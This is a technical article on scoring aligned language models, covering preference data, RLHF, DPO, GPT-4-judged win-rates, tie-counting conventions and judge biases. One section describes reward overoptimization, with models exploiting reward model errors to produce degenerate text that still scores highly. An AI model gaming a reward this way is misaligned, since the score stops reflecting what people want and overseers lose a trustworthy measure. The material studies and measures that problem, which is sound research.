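# Scoring aligned language models with GPT-4-judged win-rates and perplexity

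## Alignment methods and the two scores used to compare them

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, which lets it produce plausible sentences but gives it no particular tendency to answer questions well or refuse to help with a bank robbery. Alignment methods are meant to supply that tendency. An alignment method is any procedure, used in training or during generation, that shifts a model's answers toward what people prefer. It turns a starting model (also called the base, prior or reference model) into an aligned model. We use the term "aligned model" even when the method acts only during generation and doesn't change the model's weights.

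Researchers who propose a new alignment method have to show that it beats older ones, and many use two scores to do so. The first is the win-rate, the share of prompts on which a judge, usually a strong language model such as GPT-4, prefers the new method's answer to a baseline's. The second is perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. Researchers treat low perplexity as a sign of fluency. Using the two scores together makes sense given how alignment methods work and how they tend to fail.

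### Tokens, preferences and reward models

A language model handles text as tokens, short strings that may be a common word, a piece of a rarer word or a punctuation mark. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. After "tomatoes need plenty of", the token "water" might get 0.3, "sun" 0.25 and "gravel" far less. To generate text, the software draws a token from that distribution, appends it and repeats. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

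Ordinary training raises the probability of text that humans wrote. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) points out that this objective does not distinguish important errors, such as invented facts, from trivial ones, such as a slightly wrong synonym. People can tell the difference, so researchers collect their judgments, usually as preference data. Each record holds a prompt, two answers and a note of which answer a person preferred.

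HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless") is the best-known public example. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected it. Crowdworkers chatted with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two replies at each turn. In the helpfulness task, they asked for assistance and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful reply, so the chosen reply is the one a model should avoid. The first round yielded 44,000 helpfulness comparisons and 42,000 harmlessness comparisons. Later rounds added 74,000 on helpfulness and only 2,000 on harmlessness. Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. Its own researchers agreed with the workers' choices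 only about 63% of the time, and this noise carries over to anything trained on the labels.

*RAFT* (Dong, Xiong and colleagues, 2023) reproduces an example record in which a user wants their girlfriend to cook more. The preferred answer suggests telling her how much the user enjoys her cooking and appreciates the effort. The rejected answer asks whether the user has considered "making an effort to create more harmonious interactions".

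People cannot score the millions of answers that a training run produces, so researchers train a reward model to stand in for them. It is typically a language model with an extra output that returns a single number r for a prompt and an answer. Training assumes that the probability of a person preferring answer A to answer B is

σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and adjusts the reward model until the recorded choices become as probable as possible. Only the difference between two rewards has a meaning. A gap of 0 predicts a coin toss, a gap of 1 predicts that 73% of people prefer A, and a gap of 2 predicts 88%. The fit is never perfect. The reward model that Dong and colleagues trained on HH-RLHF ranked the preferred answer first in about three-quarters of the pairs they had held back for checking.

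### From preferences to an aligned model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model being trained generates answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), makes high-scoring answers more probable. The quantity to maximise is normally the reward minus a penalty:

r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)]

Here x is the prompt, y is the answer, π(y|x) is the probability of that answer under the model in training, and π₀(y|x) is its probability under the starting model. The average of log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) over the model's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the new distribution has moved from the old one. The term is therefore called the KL penalty, and β is its weight. Stiennon and colleagues include it to deter the model from collapsing onto one kind of answer and to keep the answers close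 to the sort that the reward model was trained on.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) pursues the same objective without a separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) starts from the known solution of the penalised problem, in which the ideal aligned model gives each answer a probability proportional to π₀(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). Solving for the reward gives β · log[π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, which cancels when comparing two answers to the same prompt. Training can therefore use the log ratio in place of a reward model's score, raising it for the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. Because the ratio includes the starting model's probabilities, π₀, training still pulls the aligned model toward the starting model.

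Best-of-N generates N answers to each query and keeps the one that the reward model scores highest, with no further training of the language model. It is a strong baseline, but it takes a lot of compute because every query requires N generations. Rafailov and colleagues found that its gains on HH-RLHF levelled off at around N = 128. Its KL divergence from the starting model is log N − (N − 1)/N, or about 3.9 for N = 128.

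### Why the reward cannot also be the test

All these methods increase an explicit or implied reward, but the reward they reach is an unreliable way to compare them. A reward model is only an approximation, and optimisation exploits its errors as well as what it gets right.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, trained a model to continue stories with positive sentiment, without a KL penalty. It produced strings like "These These These sound flowed instantly easily easily easily!", which the sentiment model gave a mean score of about +8. Stiennon and colleagues later over-optimised a summariser on purpose. Its summary of a Reddit post by a man who wanted to learn gymnastics began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby", and the same misspelt phrases recur in its summaries of different posts. Human labellers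 liked the summaries more after light optimisation but less as it continued, until the reward was negatively correlated with their preferences. Dong and colleagues accidentally produced a milder case when an early reward model gave higher scores to text with emoji and the # sign, and their language model soon used both throughout its answers.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect. Human labels would have cost too much, so a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model played the part of people. It labelled answer pairs, smaller proxy reward models learned from those labels, and the authors then optimised against the proxies while tracking the gold score. Write d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. For best-of-N the gold score followed

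d · (a − b·d)

with a and b fitted constants. It climbs to a peak at d = a/2b and is back where it began at d = a/b. Under reinforcement learning the curve has log d in place of the second d, and again rises and then falls. The authors chose the best-of-N formula on data up to N = 1,000 and then confirmed it at N = 60,000. The KL penalty did surprisingly little in their set-up: it acted like stopping early, and at a given distance the gold score was no better for it, though they warn that this may depend on their training settings. A model standing in for people is a limitation of the whole experiment, but the shape matches what Stiennon and colleagues saw with human labellers.

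DPO is also prone to overoptimization, even though it does not use a reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same curve used for reinforcement learning to DPO and related methods, with GPT-4 win-rates in place of the gold score.

Gains from more preference data grow slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the KL divergence the method is allowed. Their experiments used up to 300,000 comparisons labelled by a 70-billion-parameter gold model. Under this law, the largest useful K grows with log M, so doubling K usefully requires squaring the number of comparisons.

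A reader cannot tell from a high reward which side of the peak a method is on. Researchers needed evidence from outside the optimisation, and the failures above suggest using an outside judge to assess whether the answer is good and a separate check that the text still reads like language. Perplexity is easy to compute and can serve as that check, since an ordinary language model would assign a very low probability to "sound flowed instantly easily". Researchers use the term "alignment tax" for a loss in other qualities that comes with alignment. Bai and colleagues applied it to scores on standard benchmarks, which fell after RLHF in small models but held steady or rose in those with 13 and 52 billion parameters. Dong and colleagues applied it to fluency and diversity, and so put a perplexity column next to the reward.

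### How the pairing came about

The two scores have separate histories. Before 2023, researchers in controlled text generation, who steered models toward a topic or sentiment, used perplexity to check that the steered text remained fluent. A method that forces cheerful words into every sentence will score well on cheerfulness even if the text is no longer fluent, and alignment researchers later faced a similar problem.

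Human raters were the standard way to measure preference. Stiennon and colleagues reported how often people preferred a model's summary of a Reddit post to the poster's own. A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on human feedback won 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a conventionally trained model ten times its size. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers talk to two models at once and choose between their replies. Such comparisons are slow and expensive, and a paper with many baselines needs a lot of them.

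GPT-4 came out in March 2023, and researchers began using it for much of this work. By May, Rafailov and colleagues were using it to compute their main win-rates on summaries and dialogue. They reasoned that the true reward is unknown outside toy settings, and they ran a human study to justify the switch. In one comparison from that study, GPT-4 agreed with people 67% of the time, compared with 65% agreement between people. Dong and colleagues reported GPT-4 and human verdicts side by side on 100 prompts. In *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, Quamar, Areeb and colleagues (2025) computed win-rates with the later GPT-4.1 and listed perplexity among their standard metrics.

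### One prompt through the whole pipeline

The alignment method RAFT repeatedly generates a batch of answers to each prompt, keeps the one with the highest reward and trains the model on it. Dong and colleagues print several answers to an HH-RLHF prompt that asks how to create a greenhouse. Their starting model, already fine-tuned on the dataset's preferred answers, lists things the user "might want to think about", including whether to keep animals, and reaches the length limit mid-sentence. The model aligned with RAFT says to build a structure that can bear snow, wind and rain, and to insulate it.

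Next, a script pastes the prompt and both answers into a template for the judge, GPT-4. Dong and colleagues used a template that instructs GPT-4 to act as an impartial judge and to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. GPT-4 writes a short explanation and ends with its verdict, a letter that stands for the first answer, the second answer or a tie. The script records a win each time the verdict favors the aligned model, and after the last prompt it turns the verdicts into a win-rate.

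Perplexity is computed without a prompt template or a judge's opinion. A scoring model, which for Quamar and colleagues was Google's Gemma-2-9B, processes each answer and returns the probability it assigned to every token. If the geometric average of those probabilities is one in eight, the perplexity is 8. In a hypothetical but possible case, the aligned answer gets 8 and the rambling one gets 6 because its repeated phrase is easy to predict. The aligned model then has the worse (higher) perplexity even though it won the verdict. Papers also differ on which text they score and with which model. Dong and colleagues measured how well the aligned model itself predicts preferred answers from the dataset, instead of scoring generated answers.

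The verdict depends just as much on the judge's instructions, which results tables seldom show. Rafailov and colleagues tried two prompts on the same summaries. When GPT-4 was asked which summary better covered the important points, DPO won 47% of comparisons against a PPO baseline. When the prompt also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54%. Human raters preferred DPO in 58% of comparisons. In a judge prompt from *Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024), the judge picks which of two answers Reddit readers would be more likely to upvote. Quamar and colleagues told GPT-4.1 to compare HH-RLHF answers solely on how harmless and non-toxic they were, and to compare film reviews only on how positive they sounded, ignoring correctness and style. A win-rate measures only what the judge is told to compare, so a figure labelled "HH-RLHF" may not measure helpfulness.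 The two greenhouse answers hardly differ in harmlessness, but the harmlessness prompt forbids ties, so GPT-4.1 still has to pick a winner.

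## From pairwise verdicts to a win-rate

A researcher makes several choices to turn two sets of answers into a single percentage, including whether the judge may call a tie. Results tables show the percentage, but the choices are often in an appendix. These choices matter because the same verdicts can give 50% under one way of counting and 70% under another.

### Running the comparison

The researcher first picks prompts, usually at random from the test portion of a preference dataset. Samples tend to be small. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (Wang, Lin et al., 2026) used 300 prompts to test a method that reshapes the reward model's scores before using them to steer generation. *Test-time reward-guided alignment of language models...* (Kanai, Yoshida et al., 2025) used 100 and averaged over three trials. *Semantic-Aware Wasserstein Policy Regularization for Large Language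 Model Alignment* (Na, Na et al., 2026) used 50 and repeated the process five times.

The next choice is the baseline, which may be the starting model, an older alignment method or an answer already in the dataset. Kanai and colleagues note that earlier papers used the dataset's preferred answer. Their own baseline is best-of-N with N = 1,024, so both answers in a pair come from the same starting model.

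Both methods then answer every prompt, and the decoding settings affect the answers the judge receives. The temperature controls how often the software draws less probable tokens, and Na and colleagues report win-rates at several temperatures. The maximum length can cut an answer off mid-sentence. Wang and colleagues used a judge prompt that instructs GPT-4 not to lower an answer's score for being cut off.

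The two answers normally go to the judge in random order, because judges tend to favour one position. Some researchers also repeat the judging. *STARS* (Quamar, Areeb and colleagues, 2025), from the same group as *Adaptive Blockwise Search*, set GPT-4o's temperature to 0, judged every pair three times, reshuffling the order each time, and averaged the results.

### Direct verdicts and pairs of scores

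The judge in *STARS* names the better assistant and then gives a reason, and its prompt forbids ties. Wang and colleagues instead had GPT-4 score each answer from 1 to 10 and then explain the scores. A script picks the answer with the higher score as the winner, or records a tie if the scores are equal. Both prompts ask for the result before the explanation, and a language model generates text from left to right, so the written explanation can't influence the result.

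When GPT-4 gives two answers the same score, the script records a tie, even if GPT-4 would have picked one of them in a forced choice. The scoring prompt lists seven factors, including harmlessness and creativity, but requires a single overall score, so how a safer answer compares with a more detailed one depends on GPT-4's own weighting.

The win-rate mostly ignores the extra information in the scores, since a 9 against a 2 counts as one win and so does an 8 against a 7. The scores are also relative, because GPT-4 rates both answers in the same prompt and might rate an answer differently if it were paired with another. Scoring each answer in a separate prompt would remove the effect of order, but Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) caution in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* that turning those scores into pairwise verdicts may introduce other inconsistencies, a question they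 leave to future work.

Xu and colleagues use a finer kind of direct verdict. They read the probabilities that the judge assigns to the tokens standing for the two answers and average them over both orders of the answers, which keeps a preference of 0.51 distinct from one of 0.99.

### Five ways to count

Suppose a method gets 150 wins (W), 90 losses (L) and 60 ties (T) on 300 prompts (n). The last column of the table shows what each formula would give with 120 wins, 120 losses and the same 60 ties.

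| Convention | Formula | Result | Result if evenly matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins only | W / n | 50% | 40% |
| Ties as half | (W + T/2) / n | 60% | 50% |
| Ties dropped | W / (W + L) | 62.5% | 50% |
| Win-or-tie | (W + T) / n | 70% | 60% |
| Net wins | (W − L) / n | 20% | 0% |

A reader who takes 50% as the break-even point will misread three of the five rows. Under wins only, this method appears equal to its baseline, although it won 60 more comparisons than it lost. Under win-or-tie, a method no better than its baseline scores 60%.

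All five conventions appear in recent papers. Wang and colleagues report win-or-tie rates, which average between 66% and 70% against each of three baselines, and conclude that exploiting the reward model's errors does not explain their gains. Their lowest rate is 59.3%, for a Llama model on HH-RLHF, so the baseline won the other 40.7% of those comparisons. The published rate does not separate wins from ties, and if more than 18.6% of the verdicts were ties, the baseline won more often than the new method.

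Tie shares of that size do occur. Kanai and colleagues report wins, ties and losses separately, and ties range from 5.7% to 50% across their twelve settings. In the setting with the most ties, their method and best-of-N each won 25%, so each would have a 75% win-or-tie rate against the other.

*Stream Aligner* (Lou, Ji et al., 2025) reports net wins as a "win rate". In its method, a small model corrects a larger model's answer sentence by sentence, and the result is compared with the uncorrected answer. The reported win rate for harmlessness is 36.0%, which would be a clear loss on most other scales. A win rate that counts ties as half a win always equals (1 + net wins)/2, which here is 68%. The same table includes negative values such as −30.6%, which are impossible for an ordinary win rate. For mathematics problems, the paper uses the same label for the difference in accuracy between corrected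 and uncorrected answers.

The column heading "Win-Tie" in the main results table of *STARS* is misleading. According to the appendix, ties were not allowed, and the win-rate is wins divided by wins plus losses. Without ties, the first four formulas give the same result. The table's 60.2% for a Llama model on HH-RLHF therefore means the method beat its baseline by about 20 points, while the 59.3% from Wang and colleagues is compatible with a loss.

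Counting a tie as half a win treats the two answers as equally good. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions whether a draw means that the two models are equally capable, and recommends that rating systems account for the properties of the query. For example, a weak model and a strong one will both answer "Paris" when asked for the capital of France, and they tie because the question is easy. Kanai and colleagues publish the numbers of wins, ties and losses, which lets readers apply whichever formula they prefer.

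### What the baseline does to the number

A win-rate of 80% against a starting model depends on that model as much as on the new method. Two methods that each reach 80% have not been compared directly, and their ranking can change when they are.

For example, Na and colleagues trained Gemma-2B, a small model, with seven versions of the penalty that keeps it near the starting model, and used GPT-4 to compare the results for helpfulness on HH-RLHF prompts. The table shows three of the versions. Forward KL averages the log ratio over the starting model's distribution instead of the aligned model's, and chi-squared is another measure of distance between distributions.

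| Penalty | Win-rate against the starting model | Win-rate against the ordinary KL version |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary KL | 82.8% | – |
| Forward KL | 80.8% | 56.4% |
| Chi-squared | 79.6% | 34.4% |

Forward KL does slightly worse than ordinary KL against the starting model but wins when the two are compared directly. The small gap in the middle column could be chance, since the forward KL figure varied by about 5 points over the five repetitions. The contrast between forward KL and chi-squared is harder to dismiss, since they are 1.2 points apart against the starting model but 22 points apart against the ordinary KL version. Win-rates against the starting model don't reveal much about which version is better, because the starting model loses four times out of five.

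Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) studied this effect in *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*. They had five judges compare every pair of 22 models on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0, a benchmark of difficult user queries and creative writing tasks. They then measured how well a ranking based on a single shared baseline, or anchor, reproduces the ranking from all pairs. With DeepSeek-v3 as judge and the mid-ranked Gemma 3 27B as anchor, 5 of the 231 pairs of models came out in the wrong order. With the same judge and o3, the strongest model in the set, as anchor, 21 pairs did. The weakest models also made poor anchors.

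The reason is that o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts. When two models both lose to the anchor on a prompt, that prompt doesn't show which of them is better. For a given pair of models, only 45% of prompts on average produced different verdicts with o3 as the anchor, compared with 61% with the best anchor. The paper calculates that detecting a small advantage, where one model wins 55% of the prompts that separate the two, takes about 1,370 prompts with o3 and 1,140 with an average anchor. Using the size of each win as well as its direction lowers the second figure to 930, still more than the benchmark's 750. The paper advises against using a shared anchor for three or fewer models. Many comparisons between alignment methods are about that small, and three methods need only three direct pairings.

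### Preferences that run in a circle

Ranking methods against a shared baseline also assumes that the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C. A judge can violate this without making an obvious mistake. It might prefer A to B for accuracy, B to C for detail and C to A for brevity, because a different quality stands out in each pair.

Xu and colleagues measured how often a judge's preferences are non-transitive on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks models by their win-rate against GPT-4-Turbo. They checked the judge's preferences among four trios of models on every instruction. With GPT-4-Turbo as judge, between 4% and 8% of instructions gave a non-transitive result, and the share was highest when all three models were of similar quality. With the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was 21% to 23% for every trio. Position bias explains part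 of this, but GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were sometimes non-transitive even on instructions where swapping the order of the answers changed none of its choices. Allowing the judge to declare ties made both position bias and non-transitivity worse, which supports the forced choice in *STARS*.

The circles mostly disappear over a whole dataset. Among 20 models, Xu and colleagues found no trio whose overall win-rates formed a circle, but they did find milder inconsistencies. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o tied at 0.50, and GPT-4o beat Claude 3 Opus at a rate of 0.68, so GPT-4-Turbo should also have beaten Claude 3 Opus at 0.68. The observed rate was 0.72. Many models on a leaderboard are separated by less than those four points. When they used each of the 20 models in turn as the baseline, only 20% of the models kept the same rank throughout.

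### Turning many pairings into one ranking

The usual remedy is to let many or all of the methods meet each other and to fit a Bradley–Terry model to the results. This gives each method i a strength sᵢ and assumes that

P(i beats j) = e^(sᵢ) / (e^(sᵢ) + e^(sⱼ)).

Researchers fit the Bradley-Terry model the same way they fit a reward model, except that they estimate a strength for each method instead of a reward for each answer. Leaderboards often convert these strengths to the Elo scale used in chess, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of winning.

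The model predicts a specific win probability for two methods that have not been compared directly, because odds multiply. If A beats B with probability 0.6 and B beats C with probability 0.7, the odds are 1.5 and 2.33. Their product is 3.5, so A should beat C with probability 0.778. Transitivity alone would only require that probability to be above one half.

Results from Na and colleagues show that the prediction can fail. From the win-rates against the starting model, Bradley–Terry predicts that forward KL wins 47% of comparisons with ordinary KL and that chi-squared wins 45%. The observed rates were 56% and 34%. Fitting Bradley–Terry to results against a single baseline gives the same ranking as the raw win-rates, and its estimates for the missing comparisons rest on assumptions, so they don't replace actual results.

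Xu and colleagues found that comparing every pair of models brought their rankings closer to those of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two anonymous models. After correcting for answer length, the Kendall rank correlation rose from 82.1% with AlpacaEval's fixed baseline to 86.3% with all pairings and Bradley–Terry. Because comparing every pair is expensive, they also propose a tournament that matches each new model against opponents near its estimated strength. Each new model needs about log₂ M opponents on a leaderboard of M models, and the resulting rankings were almost as good.

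Ties need a convention here too, since the basic model has only wins and losses. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes the common shortcut, which adds half a win to each side, and two extensions that model ties directly. The Rao–Kupper extension adds a parameter for how large a difference must be for a judge to notice it. Fitted to the example of 150 wins, 90 losses and 60 ties, it gives the method a strength 1.53 times the baseline's. This is equivalent to a win-rate of 60.4% without ties, close to the 60% obtained by counting each tie as half a win. Davidson's extension sets the ratio of strengths equal to the ratio of wins to losses, which gives 62.5%, the same as dropping the ties.

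### The argument that only a win-rate will do

Zhang and Ranganath (2025) argue in *Preference learning made easy* that preference data alone support no kind of evaluation other than win-rate. On their view, those data alone can't support a measure such as the average reward, which a researcher might prefer because a win-rate depends so much on conventions.

They describe preference data with four ingredients: a distribution of prompts, two sources of answers, and a function that gives the probability of preferring one answer to the other. The researcher chooses the prompts and the sources. The preference function comes from whoever supplies the preferences. An evaluation of a model should then meet two conditions:

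- **Preference-consistency.** With one prompt, one possible answer from the model and one from the baseline, the model's score must rise whenever the probability of preferring its answer rises.
- **Prevalence-consistency.** Scores must average in proportion to frequency. If a model gives one kind of answer 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, its score is 0.7 times the score of the first kind plus 0.3 times the score of the second. The same holds for mixtures of prompts and of baseline answers.

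Prevalence-consistency breaks any evaluation down into single cases, and preference-consistency determines how to score each case. Zhang and Ranganath prove that the only evaluations left have the form

E[ h( P(y preferred to y₀ | x) ) ],

where x is a prompt, y the model's answer, y₀ the baseline's answer, E the average over all three, and h any strictly increasing function. If h leaves the probability unchanged, this is the ordinary win-rate.

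The result still leaves some freedom in choosing h, and the choice can change a ranking. Suppose that on two equally common prompts, method A's answers are preferred with probabilities 0.9 and 0.45, and method B's with 0.7 and 0.7. The ordinary win-rate puts B ahead, 70% to 67.5%. If h is the logarithm of the odds, A is ahead, because that function gives more weight to near-certain wins. Average reward is equivalent to using the log-odds, but only if people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry formula. Another common measure, the share of dataset pairs that a model ranks correctly, fails prevalence-consistency because it includes answers the model might almost never give.

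The two conditions also help choose between tie conventions. If a tie means a preference probability of one half, "ties as half" and "net wins" satisfy both conditions. "Wins only" scores a tie the same as a loss, and "win-or-tie" scores it the same as a win, so both violate preference-consistency. Dropping ties violates prevalence-consistency. For example, if a model has 10 wins and 90 ties on 100 easy prompts, and 40 wins and 60 losses on 100 hard ones, its win-rates without ties are 100% and 40%. These average 70%, but the pooled rate is 50 out of 110, or 45%.

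One of the proof's conditions, prevalence-consistency, is open to dispute. It requires plain averaging, so a model that is excellent on 95 prompts and dangerous on 5 can outscore one that is good on all 100. Someone who cares about the worst answers has reason to reject this condition. The theorem also covers only what follows from preference data. Perplexity doesn't depend on preferences, so reporting it needs a separate justification.

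When GPT-4 replaces people as the judge, the win-rate is calculated the same way but measures GPT-4's preferences under a particular judging prompt. Adding more test prompts only makes that measurement more precise. The result can differ from the human win-rate even if GPT-4 always picks the answer most people prefer. If 60% of people prefer the new method's answer on each test prompt, the human win-rate is 60%, but GPT-4's would be 100%.

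## How answer order, length and style sway the judge

The judge may favour the answer it reads first, the longer one or the one with bullet points, so a win-rate can change for reasons unrelated to answer quality. Researchers have measured each of these effects by changing one feature of an answer and checking how the verdict changes.

### Answer order

Position bias is a judge's tendency to favour an answer because of where it stands in the prompt. To measure it, researchers judge each pair twice and swap the answers the second time. The flip rate is the share of pairs on which the verdict changes, whichever position gains. A separate measure shows whether one position gains overall. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compute it over both orders as

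|P(first answer wins) − 0.5|.

A judge that changes its verdict on 20% of pairs when the answers are swapped, favouring the answer shown first in half of those pairs and the answer shown second in the other half, has a flip rate of 0.2 and a position bias of 0.

GPT-4's verdict can depend on which answer comes first. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators*, had it compare answers from two chatbots, Vicuna-13B and ChatGPT, to 80 questions. Vicuna won 51.3% of the comparisons when its answer came first and 23.8% when it came second. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 37 questions, a flip rate of 46.3%, although the prompt included an instruction to ignore the order. Against the much weaker Alpaca-13B, Vicuna won 92.5% in either position, and four verdicts changed.

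Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, made the test harder by having GPT-3.5 write both answers to each question in MT-Bench, their set of 80 two-part prompts. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders on 65% of pairs, favoured the first answer on 30% and favoured the second on 5%. Consistency fell to 51.2% when GPT-4 had to give two scores instead of a verdict, the format used in *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment*. Consistency was 86% on mathematics and coding questions and 42% on writing. It rose to 98.8% when GPT-3.5's answers were compared with those of the weak LLaMA-13B. Order mostly affects the verdict when the answers are similar in quality, which is common in alignment papers because both answers often come from the same starting model.

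The favoured position also depends on the task. *An Empirical Analysis on Large Language Models in Debate Evaluation* (2024) found that GPT-4 leaned toward the second debater.

### Shuffling and judging twice

Most papers randomize the order of the two answers. Suppose a method wins 130 of 300 comparisons and loses 80 regardless of order, and in the other 90 the judge picks whichever answer comes first. The method would score 73.3% if its answers always came first and 43.3% if they always came second. Choosing the order at random for each pair gives an expected win-rate of 58.3% and favors neither side on average. But the 90 verdicts that depend on order are then random, which alone gives the win-rate a standard deviation of 1.6 points. A second shuffle of the same answers could easily move the result by two points.

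Judging every pair in both orders removes that noise and identifies the 90 pairs on which the judge gives no consistent verdict. Zheng and colleagues count these as ties, which gives a win-rate of 58.3% if a tie is half a win and 61.9% if ties are dropped. Wang, Li and colleagues average each answer's scores over the two orders. Both methods double the cost of judging, and neither produces a consistent verdict on those 90 pairs, which make up 30% of the prompts.

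Turning reversals into ties can also discard correct verdicts. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried this on LLMBar, a benchmark in which one answer is clearly better and the other is superficially appealing. GPT-4o was right on 73.4% of pairs when it judged one order and 62.3% when both orders had to agree. Part of that drop occurs because Soumik scored a tie as an error, while a win-rate would usually give it half a point.

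### Position bias in newer judges

Norman and colleagues audited 21 judges from nine providers in March and April 2026. On 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons, position bias ranged from 0.002 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model from Alibaba. The table also lists flip rates, including those on JudgeBench, a benchmark of harder questions with objectively correct answers. The audit did not measure flip rates for GPT-4o.

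| Judge | Released | Position bias (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (MT-Bench) | Flip rate (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 0.045 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | April 2025 | 0.053 | 0.078 | 0.181 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | April 2025 | 0.125 | 0.122 | 0.219 |
| Qwen 3 8B | April 2025 | 0.192 | 0.189 | 0.367 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 0.004 | 0.038 | 0.022 |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 0.083 | 0.114 | 0.105 |

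OpenAI's models did not become less biased with each release, but the auditors had switched off built-in reasoning in GPT-5.4 and several other judges, and the results might differ with it on. The flip rates are well below those of 2023, though much of the difference may come from the test. Zheng and colleagues used two answers from the same model, while the audit used answers from different models, and some pairs were far apart in quality.

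For nine of the 17 judges with both figures, position bias exceeds half the flip rate, which would be impossible if every verdict named a winner. When a judge picks the same answer in both orders, each position gets one win, and when it reverses its verdict, one position gets both. The excess most likely comes from ties, which MT-Bench allows. A judge that often calls a tie gives the first answer fewer wins even if it has no preference for a position. Ties may account for some of GPT-5.4's position bias of 0.083.

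Low position bias on one task is also weak evidence of low bias on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a position bias of only 0.041 in the audit. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested it on summaries and found 908 comparisons in which the order swayed it. In 794 of those it chose the summary shown second both times, and in one it chose the summary shown first both times. GPT-4o-mini also leaned toward the second summary, but when it judged answers in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the first answer won on 21 of 29 questions. Small, cheap judges can be far less stable than any in the table. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) measured inconsistency of 25.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

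### Longer answers

Length bias is a judge's tendency to favour longer answers beyond what their quality warrants. It is hard to measure because longer answers often contain more information. Zheng and colleagues therefore lengthened 23 answers without adding information, by putting a reworded copy of each answer's numbered list in front of the original list. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded version 91.3% of the time, while GPT-4 did so only 8.7% of the time, or in two of the 23 cases.

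GPT-4 did worse when padding was less obvious. Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, had it write answers of about 100 or 50 words, some with deliberate mistakes, and then judge them against each other. Its judgments gave long answers with several minor factual errors an Elo rating of 1206 and short correct ones 1096, a gap that corresponds to a 65% win-rate for the answers with errors. Human experts rated the two about equally, at 1024 and 1029.

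*OffsetBias* (2024) suggests a rough threshold: length became influential once the worse answer was more than twice as long as the better one.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

The best-known remedy for length bias is a statistical correction. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) introduced it for the AlpacaEval benchmark, in which GPT-4 Turbo is both the judge and the baseline. Without it, GPT-4 Turbo won 64.3% of comparisons with its own standard answers when asked for as much detail as possible, but 22.9% when asked to be concise.

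The correction fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. The probability that the judge prefers model m's answer to baseline b's answer on instruction x is

σ( (θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(Δ/s) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ ),

where σ is the same function that turns a reward gap into a probability. The first term is the general difference in strength between the two models. In the second, Δ is the length of m's answer minus the length of b's, s is the standard deviation of those differences, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdict for this pair of models. The function tanh levels off, so the hundredth extra sentence counts for less than the first. The third term allows for some instructions being harder for the baseline than others.

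After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set Δ to zero for every instruction and average the resulting probabilities. This average estimates how often the judge would prefer m if each of its answers were as long as the baseline's. For example, suppose the strength term is −0.4, φ is 0.8, m's answers are one standard deviation longer than the baseline's and the instruction term is zero. The uncorrected probability is σ(−0.4 + 0.8 × 0.76), or 55%. Removing the length term lowers it to σ(−0.4), or 40%. As with an ordinary win-rate, a model still scores 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns 40% into 60%.

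The table shows scores for four models under the concise, standard and detailed instructions.

| Model | Raw win-rate (%) | Length-controlled win-rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 / 50.0 / 64.3 | 41.9 / 50.0 / 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 / 18.3 / 24.6 | 23.0 / 23.7 / 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 / 15.8 / 23.2 | 21.6 / 30.2 / 33.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 / 9.2 / 12.8 | 15.8 / 19.3 / 22.0 |

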